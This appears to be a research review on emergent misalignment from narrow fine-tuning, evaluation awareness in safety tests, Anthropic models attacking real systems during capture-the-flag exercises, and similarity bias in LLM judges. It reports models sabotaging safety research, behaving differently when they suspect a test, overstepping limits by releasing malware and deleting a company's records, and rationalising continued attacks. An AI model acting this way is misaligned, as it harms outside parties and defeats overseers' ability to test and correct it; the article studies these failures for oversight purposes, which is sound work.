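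A small survey can't show how many experts would have been wrong, but it is better evidence than opinions formed afterwards, which differed even among the journal's referees. One found the spread from insecure code to hostility towards people "very surprising". Another called it "readily explicable", because earlier work had found a single direction in models' activations that controls whether they refuse harmful requests. On that view, narrow training had switched off refusals everywhere. The researchers replied that refusing a harmful request is different from volunteering harm in answer to a harmless one. The third control supports them, because the model trained to comply with harmful requests behaved differently from the one trained on insecure code.

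### Other data with the same effect

Training data other than code can cause the same effect. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences generated by a model instructed to be evil. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned model became misaligned, most strongly when the test questions had the same structure as the training examples. The insecure-code model also gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer inside a Python template. Other researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

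Training data can have broad effects even when each example looks acceptable. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics answers in dry academic prose. The answers were factually defensible and passed content moderation, but leaned right. The model's views then moved right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, while fine-tuning on left-leaning answers moved them left. Its answers to questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing barely changed.

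A version of GPT-4.1 was trained on 100 answers about music, written as a conservative country-music fan might write them. On open questions, such as what it thought of a particular group of people, 51% of its answers contained extreme content, compared with 0% for the original model. A developer who checked each training answer for false or offensive statements would not have predicted this.

*Nature*'s referees asked whether the effect matters outside artificial experiments. Evans points to work at Anthropic in which a Claude model learned to cheat on coding tasks in a setup close to the company's normal training. The model became misaligned more broadly, and tried to sabotage safety research when the researchers used it on a real codebase.

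### Predicting the spread from distance

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the spread looks mysterious only because people judge relatedness by subject. They tested whether distances inside the model before any harmful training predict where misalignment will appear.

1. Take 2,000 real user prompts and keep the 822 that a model instructed to be evil answered in a clearly harmful way. This removes prompts with little scope for a harmful answer.
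2. Run the original model on the prompts in the fine-tuning data. Record its activations at the last token of each prompt and average them to find the centre of the data, c.
3. Run the original model on each test prompt to get its embedding x, and calculate its distance from the centre as 1 − cos(x, c).
4. Fine-tune the model, collect its answers to the test prompts, and have GPT-5.4 score each answer for evilness from 0 to 100.
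5. Sort the test prompts by distance, divide them into groups of at most 20, and correlate the groups' distances with their average evilness.

Suppose each prompt's embedding has only two numbers, and the two fine-tuning prompts are at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Their centre is (0.9, 0.3). The cosine distance from the centre is 0.18 for a test prompt at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.68 for one at (0, 1), so the first should get the more harmful answer.

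The study tested 12 combinations of six open models and four datasets (insecure code and the three kinds of bad advice). The correlation was negative in all 12 and averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the average for the same models was only −0.07, so the nearby prompts were not simply ones they already answered badly.

Li and colleagues also checked whether distance was a stand-in for how open-ended a prompt is, since a request for a poem leaves more room for harm than a request for a translation. For the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data, but insecure code showed no strong tendency of this kind. Eight of the 12 combinations used the advice datasets, so open-endedness may account for part of their correlations. The four insecure-code combinations are better evidence, and their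 correlations averaged −0.75 even on the full set of 2,000 prompts.

### How strong the prediction is

A correlation of −0.73 between groups of prompts says less about single prompts than it seems to, because averaging removes most of the variation within each group. If r is the correlation across single prompts, and the rest of the variation is random, the correlation across groups of 20 is roughly

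r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/20)

If r is −0.23, this gives −0.73. Distance would then explain only about 5% of the variation between single prompts. The true figure may be higher, but the grouped result can't rule out a figure this low. Distance could therefore be a good guide to which kinds of prompt are at risk but a poor guide to whether a particular prompt is.

The reported figure also comes from whichever layer gave the best correlation for each combination, which makes the result look stronger. However, the correlation was negative across many layers. The judge adds noise, since its scores correlated at only 0.60 with human scores on 200 answers.

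The choice of distance measure matters too. For Gemma-3 trained on insecure code, using straight-line distance instead of cosine distance reversed the sign of the correlation, because straight-line distance mostly tracked the length of the embeddings. In one analysis of that model, the cosine similarities all lay between 0.95 and 0.99, so the cosine distances ran only from 0.01 to 0.05. An overseer could use them to rank prompts but not to set a general safety threshold.

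The clearest failure came when Li and colleagues altered the eight questions from the original study without changing their meaning, either by paraphrasing them or by adding random tokens to the end. The random tokens alone made the average evilness of a question's answers vary by 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. Simple distance hardly predicted which versions would do worse.

| Model and training data | Change to the question | Correlation with distance | Correlation with fitted direction |
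|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Random ending | −0.06 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Paraphrase | −0.23 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Random ending | −0.10 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Random ending | −0.12 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.33 |

A good predictor would have a strongly negative correlation in the distance column and a strongly positive one in the last column, which shows the researchers' improved method. This method finds the direction away from the centre along which evilness rises fastest. It worked moderately well in every row, but fitting the direction requires evilness scores from the fine-tuned model, so researchers can't use it as a warning before training.

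The study also did not include human ratings of how similar the test prompts were to the training data. Someone shown a thousand requests for medical advice might well say that a request for relationship advice is more like them than a request for a translation is. The results show that distances in the model help predict the spread, but not that they predict it better than human judgements would.

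### The same content in another format

If closeness to the training data matters, changing the form of the data should change the effect. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, so that a false claim about who may donate blood became a function that returned the wrong answer. They also converted to code a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on the original version of that dataset also causes some misalignment. Finally, they rewrote insecure code as advice to a programmer. The misalignment rate fell in every case, by 52.5% on average.

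The effect weakened when advice was rewritten as code, which fits the distance account because the test questions look more like advice than like code. But the effect also weakened when insecure code was rewritten as advice. Under that account, it should have grown stronger, because the rewriting brought the training data closer to the test questions.

One explanation is that the rewriting changed more than the format. In the original example, the assistant supplies a faulty web-address check without mentioning the fault, while in the rewritten one it points out the fault and says fixing it is unnecessary. A reader would see possible sabotage in the first reply and carelessness in the second. The experiment shows that a dataset's apparent content doesn't determine its effect, but it doesn't establish that format was the cause.

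### The persona account

A rival explanation is that models learn to represent many kinds of speaker before fine-tuning. Their original training text includes speakers from careful doctors to fictional villains, and a model has to represent these characters to predict the text well. Fine-tuning on bad answers could strengthen the representation of a malicious or reckless character, because that makes the bad answers more likely. The fine-tuned model would then behave badly on every subject, because the character does.

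Evans adds an argument from simplicity. An assistant that secretly sabotages Python code but is otherwise honest and kind would be a very strange character, and hardly any text describes one. An assistant that is bad in general fits the same training examples and is much more familiar.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a character inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many features, most of them inactive at any one time. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data, then tested whether strengthening each one made the original model misaligned.

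The feature with the strongest effect responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations made such answers less common. Several of the other top features relate to sarcasm. When the researchers rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, the models sometimes wrote of adopting a "bad boy persona".

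Wang and colleagues note that people describe the training task as writing insecure code and its result as being generally evil, but that these descriptions don't capture what fine-tuning changes inside the model.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature caused as many as 62% of answers to be misaligned. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that the character comes from ordinary human writing.

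### Removing the persona during training

Nadaf tested the persona account on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, by identifying the persona before any harmful training. The model read the same reply twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the reply's wording didn't change, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking.

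Nadaf repeated this for many replies in four subject areas, including code, and kept the four main directions of difference in each area, which together form a subspace. The four subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on a scale where 1 means identical, while random subspaces would overlap by about 0.0008.

To remove a direction u of length 1 from an embedding x, one calculates

x′ = x − (x · u)u

For example, if u = (0, 1), removing u turns (10, 1) into (10, 0). Nadaf removed the whole persona subspace in this way throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the model without fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned, while adding a random direction didn't have this effect.

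The experiment supports a causal role for the subspace, but the removal may have worked too broadly. The narrow bad behaviour that the training was supposed to teach also fell from 90% to 0%, so the model may have had nothing to spread to other topics. Nadaf acknowledges that the results can't show whether the method removed a disposition to misbehave or the ability to represent a bad character at all. When the subspace was removed only after fine-tuning, about two-thirds of the misalignment remained, so it may also arise through other routes.

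Another result fits poorly with the explanation based on intent. In this model, training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while training on the educational version led to them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Betley and colleagues found the reverse in GPT-4o. Nadaf did find the expected difference in the first training step, but it was small.

### What each account explains

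Li and colleagues regard their results as evidence against the persona account. They argue that if fine-tuning replaced the assistant with an evil character, misalignment should not depend on distance to the training data. They compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models, which were either told to be evil or shown eight examples of evil answers. The table gives the correlation between distance and evilness.

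| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Instructed to be evil | Shown evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

On average the instructed models show almost no correlation (−0.08), but this average combines large positive and large negative values. Instructing Olmo to be evil produced the same pattern as fine-tuning. The comparison is good evidence against a complete switch of character that shows equally on every prompt, but few defenders of the persona account claim such a switch. Evans describes a mixture in which sometimes the helpful assistant answers and sometimes misaligned characters do. Prompts that resemble the training data might bring out the misaligned characters more often.

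A second argument is that misaligned models may not all change in the same way. Soligo and colleagues had found that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice have nearly the same misalignment direction in their activations. But in Olmo, Li and colleagues found a cosine of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, and only −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. A single evil persona can't easily explain this, but several different ones could. Wang and colleagues also found that the insecure-code model had the most distinctive pattern of active features and misbehaviour.

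The distance account has a larger gap, because the main version of its measure uses only the training prompts, not the answers. The secure-code dataset pairs the same kind of coding requests with safe code, so its centre should lie in almost the same place, yet it caused no similar misalignment. Distance can therefore suggest where an effect will appear, but not whether one will occur or why it takes the form of malice. The persona account offers a reason for the malice and for the harmlessness of secure code, but it doesn't predict which prompts will bring the malice out.

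The two accounts may both be right, with fine-tuning strengthening a character that the model already represents and closeness to the data affecting how often it appears. Three experiments would help to separate them:

- Compare prompts at equal distances from the training data, and check whether those that activate the persona features more get worse answers. Then compare prompts with equal persona activity at different distances.
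- Measure distances for the educational dataset in a model where an educational purpose does remove the effect. If its centre lies about as close to the test prompts as that of the insecure code, distance can't explain the difference.
- Repeat the removal experiment with insecure code, and use a security scanner to check whether the model still learns to write flaws. If it does, and broad misalignment still disappears, the persona subspace carries the spread and not the lesson itself.

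*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is sceptical of the internal evidence generally. The researchers produced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, but found that it was sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to correct the models almost at once, but this was largely an effect of the answers' length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. Nadaf replies that the fault lay in the good answers written for that study, so this weakens claims about easy fixes more than it weakens the original finding.

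### What an overseer could measure before training

Distance is the easiest measurement to make. An overseer with access to the model's activations can use them to rank a large sample of real user prompts by their distance from the planned training data, then test the fine-tuned model on the closest ones first. This is a better use of effort than relying on eight fixed questions. The tests should include several formats and wordings of each prompt, because distance doesn't predict the effects of paraphrase.

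Distance can't show whether the data will do harm, so the overseer also has to examine the answers. One method is to put a few training examples in the original model's instructions and ask it about other subjects. Graham and colleagues used five examples at a time and found that this indicated the direction of the later shift but understated its size. A clean result doesn't rule out harm, though. According to a referee's summary in the *Peer Review File*, insecure code did not cause misalignment when the researchers gave it as examples instead of fine-tuning on it. If the persona account is right, it may also help to ask what sort of person would have written all the answers in the dataset, since checking them one at a time can miss what they suggest together.

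Another candidate, Nadaf's first-step measurement, calculates how the first training update would change the probability of misaligned answers to each test prompt. It correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes that followed. Much of this correlation reflected how easily answers to each prompt shift under any training, and the correlation also held for the educational data, so the measurement can't distinguish harmful data from harmless data.

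Forecasts may eventually combine such clues. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a benchmark with 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure. A forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given kind of failure. The study's own forecaster performs well above chance without access to the model, which suggests that the data alone can help predict failures.

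When the stakes justify an extra training run, the overseer can fine-tune a trial copy before fine-tuning the real model. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples and found that the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5% bad data, while their behavioural test first detected misalignment at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The trial copy also needs separate tests for different kinds of misbehaviour, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one kind.

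## Safety tests: whether a test resembles real use

Developers usually test a model for dangerous behaviour before they release it. The results are useful only if the model behaves the same way with real users. It may behave differently if it can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A simulated office may look real to the overseer who designed it, while the model groups it with other tests.

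Suppose a model misbehaves on 5% of real tasks but on only 0.1% of the tasks it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 90% of tests, 1,000 test runs would produce about 6 failures, while 1,000 real tasks would produce 50. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct the estimate.

A model can also mistake a real system for a simulated one. In 2026 Anthropic reported four incidents in which its models attacked real systems during security tests.

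### Three ways to measure evaluation awareness

The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Needham and colleagues tried this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), they found that leading models did better than chance. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that questioning a model afterwards doesn't reveal whether it recognized the test while answering. The question itself may introduce the idea of a test.

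Researchers can estimate how often a model recognizes tests by searching its answers and written reasoning for remarks about them. This estimate is only a lower bound, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Outside researchers also see only part of the reasoning of many commercial models.

The third method is to train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the model's activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference between their activations gives a direction

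v = (1/n) Σ (a(x⁺) − a(x⁻))

where a(x⁺) and a(x⁻) are the activations for the real-user prompt and the evaluator prompt. The score of a new prompt is how far its activations lie along v. If the real-user prompts averaged (3, 1) and the evaluator prompts (1, 1), only the first number would count, and a new prompt at (2.5, 4) would look more like real use than one at (1.2, 4).

They tried this on six open models, using real user messages and questions from MASK, a test of honesty. At each model's best layer, a randomly chosen real message looked more like real use than a randomly chosen test question more than 70% of the time. The two sets also differ in subject and style, which may explain part of this result. An earlier study of Llama-3.3-70B, *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), found that probes correctly identified existing safety tests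 as tests.

The models rarely mentioned tests, however. GPT-5.4 rated 3,000 answers from each model for signs of awareness, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers received the lowest score. Heidari and colleagues found that the correlation between these ratings and the probe's scores was below 0.19 in every model.

A high correlation was impossible because the remarks were so rare. Even in the model with the most remarks, only 6.1% of answers showed signs of awareness. If those answers had come from exactly the prompts the probe scored as most like tests, the rank correlation would still have been only about √(3 × 0.061 × 0.939) = 0.41. But in four of the six models, the probe's highest correlation was below that of a random direction, so the two measures do seem to disagree. Pushing activations towards the test side of the probe did make models mention tests more often, so the direction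 can influence these remarks without predicting which prompts will produce them.

### Does awareness change behaviour?

A model may recognize a test and still behave as it would in real use. The evidence on this is mixed:

- *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites an Anthropic experiment that suppressed stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then misbehaved more in some "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model with an opportunity to do wrong.
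- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models acted covertly. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who made similar edits to the reasoning of open models and found small effects at most.
- *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* cites a study of 25 models by Sheshadri and colleagues, which found a "compliance gap" above 1% in only five of them. A compliance gap is a difference in how readily a model complies depending on whether it thinks it is under observation.

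When a model is aware that it is being tested, the test can overstate a danger as well as hide it. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models may comply more readily with harmful requests if they see no real consequences.

A model may also still recognize a test after its remarks about tests are removed. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a piece of code handles) more often in tests than in real use. They resampled one model's reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. It still used type hints more often in tests, by 7 percentage points, and in a smaller model the gap was 65 points. Training had deliberately created this habit, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary models act on awareness they don't state. But it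 does show that a model can, so the small effects Knecht and colleagues found don't rule out larger effects from unstated awareness.

### Do more realistic tests help?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two features that could reveal to a model that it is being tested. One is the environment, such as a simulated tool that returns implausible results. The other is the task, such as a request that a model would rarely receive in real use.

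To separate them, the researchers took coding tasks from their own staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and ran the same tasks in a simulated copy of it. They showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was more likely to come from a test. Most models did worse than guessing, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But every model tested could still tell the sabotage tests from ordinary real use, so the realistic environment hid the simulation only when the task was ordinary.

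*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that a model's awareness of being tested depends on how plausible the task is, not on how realistic the scenario is. An overseer who makes the simulated emails and files in a test more realistic may therefore not reduce that awareness.

Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still be valid when the task itself makes the model suspect it is being tested. If the model would receive the same request in real use, it would be suspicious there too, and should behave the same way. This argument is sound when tests and real use contain the same tasks, but it helps less with rare, high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models, which safety tests often cover.

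The researchers found no sabotage by the four models they tested, but they acknowledge that they could have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

OpenAI has compared test results with what happened after release, which is closer to what an overseer needs to know. Its Deployment Simulation method recreates real use as closely as possible. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.2 recognized conventional tests as tests with 99.72% probability, and that the new method sharply reduced that probability. OpenAI said the method accurately predicted the risk of most kinds of attack. The predicted and actual levels differed by a factor of ten or more in only one case, a form of cheating by GPT-5.4 called "Calculator Hacking".

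### Awareness in current models

Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, mentioned evaluation in its reasoning much more than GPT-5.6 Sol did. According to Forkast, the testing organization Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at high effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable across settings, and says readers should consider the awareness findings alongside the test results.

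Models that remark more often on being tested are not always better at recognizing tests. In Anthropic's automated tests, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6. According to the online summary *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently. In the AISI tests, with reasoning on, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned the possibility of a test in 17% of cases, compared with 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet the Opus 4.5 preview was slightly better at identifying tests when asked, so an overseer who looked only at the remarks would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

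### When models took real systems for simulated ones

The four Anthropic incidents all happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, believed the environments had no internet connection, and that Anthropic told the models so. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't say which systems the models were allowed to attack.

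These exercises looked like those Anthropic had run since February 2025, but in three of the four incidents, the model had lost its practice target or repeatedly failed the task there before it looked elsewhere. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records. An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

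In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour, because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems were simulated. By September it had changed its view, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* concludes that the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in a biased way to justify continuing. The assessment found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, partly because of increased uncertainty after the incidents.

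### Mistaken similarity, misleading instructions or recklessness?

The false statement about internet access helps explain why the models first thought what they found was part of the exercise. It can't fully explain their behavior, because Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. In a separate AISI test, Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that those testers had deliberately given it internet access.

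If the models attacked only because they mistook real systems for simulated ones, evidence that the systems were real should have stopped them. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcripts and rerunning the models from chosen points.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | Said the target might be real in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but acted outside the exercise about as often (45%) |
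| Mythos 5 | Explicit statement that the system was real | Abandoned its original route in every replay, though 22% looked for a simulated alternative |
| Internal model | Statement in its own reasoning that the system was real | Stopped in 100% of replays instead of 5.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing a long-established business | Engaged the target in 67% of replays instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice that access was not permitted | Engaged the target in 23% of replays, mostly just to read data |

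Recklessness explains more of the Mythos 5 incident than mistaken similarity does. The model could recognize evidence that a system was real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output on its own, they judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly did so for only 1% of its actions. Part of this gap arises because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while nobody asked the original model. But the original model described the outputs as part of the simulation 72% of the time, so it hadn't just ignored the question. The context changed which group a case seemed to belong to, as it did with Tversky's countries.

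Even a sincere belief that a system is probably simulated would not justify the attack. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5%. At that probability, the attack is worthwhile only if completing the exercise is worth more than 5% of the harm that attacking a real system would do. Solving a practice puzzle is worth very little compared with harm to a stranger's computers. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing despite this risk, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less instead of stopping.

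Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that anything it could reach from the exercise network was part of the exercise. Because its mistake was about permission, a notice about access affected it but a business record did not. It questioned its authorization in only 1.5% of replays, so carelessness also contributed.

Mistaken similarity explains most of the internal model's behavior. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica, and eventually stopped when it recognized a real company. In replays, making that company look fictional reduced the rate of stopping from 5.5% to zero. But the model also interpreted the evidence in a biased way, and the task gave it no acceptable way to give up. When Anthropic added a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model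 used it every time within four turns of losing its target.

These experiments have limits. A statement inserted into a model's reasoning influences the model much more than evidence it finds for itself. The replays also began from transcripts in which the models were already pursuing the task aggressively, and Anthropic used other models to classify most of the results.

Clearer instructions would probably have helped, but their effect might not have lasted through the actual runs, which took between 10 and 34 hours. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in 40% when it came three turns earlier.

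### Training in simulated environments

Anthropic suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because many of their training environments are simulated. It found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning (training by reward) episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that a website or program was fake. In those cases it was right about the website. This behaviour became less common during training, so training doesn't seem to have consistently rewarded it. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

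If this explanation is right, realistic tests have a drawback. Making simulations realistic enough that a model can't recognize a test also makes it harder for the model to recognize a real system. Suppose 99 of every 100 systems a model encounters are simulated, and it sees a detail that is ten times as common in real systems as in simulated ones. The chance that the system is real is then 10/(10 + 99), or about 9%. If developers improve their simulations until the detail is only twice as common in real systems, the chance falls to about 2%.

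In a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had said that at least part of the situation was fake. The situation was in fact simulated, so the results can't show how these models would treat a real system. But the newer models were less likely to take severely harmful actions even when they concluded that the environment was fake, which suggests that they were both less reckless and less inclined to assume a simulation.

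One likely reason is training on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the model earns a reward only by accepting that it can't finish. Anthropic left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now calls that a mistake. A version trained with more of them averaged 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Training a model to respect limits even in systems it believes are simulated also avoids the drawbacks of realistic tests, because its good behaviour doesn't depend on telling simulated systems from real ones.

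## Automated oversight: when the judge is another model

In many of the studies described so far, a model graded the answers, and Anthropic used other models to classify most of the replays of its security incidents. Developers also use models as graders when they train and test their systems, because models are faster and cheaper than people. Researchers call a model that grades another model's output an LLM judge.

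A model acting as judge groups cases by its own measure of similarity instead of a human's. If it groups them the way the overseen model does, it might predict failures that would surprise a person. But it might also make the same mistakes as the overseen model and so approve them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measures how much models' mistakes overlap and how this affects oversight.

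### Why raw agreement misleads

How often two models give the same answer is a poor measure of how similar they are, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. If two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 81% of questions. Both are wrong on 1%, and on a third of those they pick the same wrong option. Chance agreement is therefore 0.81 + 0.01/3 ≈ 0.813.

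Chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) corrects for this in the same way as error consistency, using the observed agreement c_obs and the chance agreement c_exp:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If the two models agree on 95% of questions, κ is (0.95 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.73. Two models that are each right half the time have a chance agreement of 0.33, so they would have the same κ if they agreed on 82% of questions.

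Unlike error consistency, CAPA counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same answer. It can also use the probabilities that models give to each option. For one question, observed agreement is then

Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

summed over the options o and averaged over all questions. This is the chance that answers drawn at random from the two models would match. If one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top answers differ but their observed agreement is 0.50 instead of 0. For chance agreement, the average probability that each model gives to the right option takes the place of its accuracy.

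The chance baseline assumes that mistakes spread evenly over the wrong options, although one is often more tempting. This assumption matters little for accurate models but more for weak ones. If one wrong option attracts 80% of mistakes and the other two 10% each, two unrelated models with 50% accuracy would have a CAPA of 0.12 instead of 0. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) avoids the assumption by estimating from other models how often wrong answers to each question coincide.

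### A judge that shares the model's mistakes

Two models with 90% accuracy could agree on 95 of 100 questions. Both are right on 88, and each is right on 2 that the other gets wrong. Both are wrong on the remaining 8, and they give the same wrong answer on 7 of those. Suppose one model grades the other by checking whether their answers match. The table compares this judge with an equally accurate one whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the model being graded.

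| | Similar judge | Unrelated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes caught, out of 10 | 3 | 9.7 |
| Right answers marked wrong, out of 90 | 2 | 9 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 100 | 91 | 90.7 |
| Score given to the model | 95% | 81% |

The two judges give almost the same number of correct verdicts, so an overseer who compared only their accuracy would not see that the similar judge misses 7 of the 10 mistakes. The example is simplified, because a real judge reads the whole answer and may notice an error that it would have made itself.

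In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) graded models using the answers of another model, the judge, as the key. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

Goel and colleagues tested models as judges of free-text answers. They gave 39 models 8,707 hard exam questions, once as multiple choice and once without options. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's CAPA with each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice questions (41% versus 51%).

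Across models, the share of answers a judge passed had an average correlation of 0.84 with the model's similarity to the judge, as measured by CAPA. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because better models should score higher and also tend to resemble capable judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Similarity therefore accounted for roughly 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy did not explain. The judges were all open models from 2024, and the study shows only a correlation. To prove that similarity raises scores, researchers would need to make a model less similar to its judge without making it worse, then check whether its score falls.

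### Learning from a supervisor with different knowledge

Models also supervise training by labelling the examples that another model learns from. In "weak-to-strong" training, a stronger student learns from a weaker supervisor's labels and can end up better than the supervisor. Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of small models on 15 language tasks each. The students began with an average accuracy of 75.1%, which was 4.1 points below their supervisors, who had already trained on correct labels. Training raised the students' average by 7.4 points, putting it above the supervisors' average.

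Students that were less similar to their supervisors gained more. The correlation between similarity, measured by CAPA, and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student.

To see where the gains came from, the researchers also trained a version of each student on correct labels. On test questions that this version got right and the supervisor got wrong, the student trained by the supervisor was right 71.9% of the time. This accuracy must come from ability the student already had. On questions that only the supervisor got right, the student was right 42.2% of the time, compared with about 12% when both the supervisor and the version trained on correct labels were wrong, so it had also learned from the supervisor. If it had acquired all of the supervisor's knowledge, it could have gained up to 14.1 points, compared with 11.2 from correct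 labels alone. A student has less to learn from a supervisor that is more similar to it.

### Do better models make the same mistakes?

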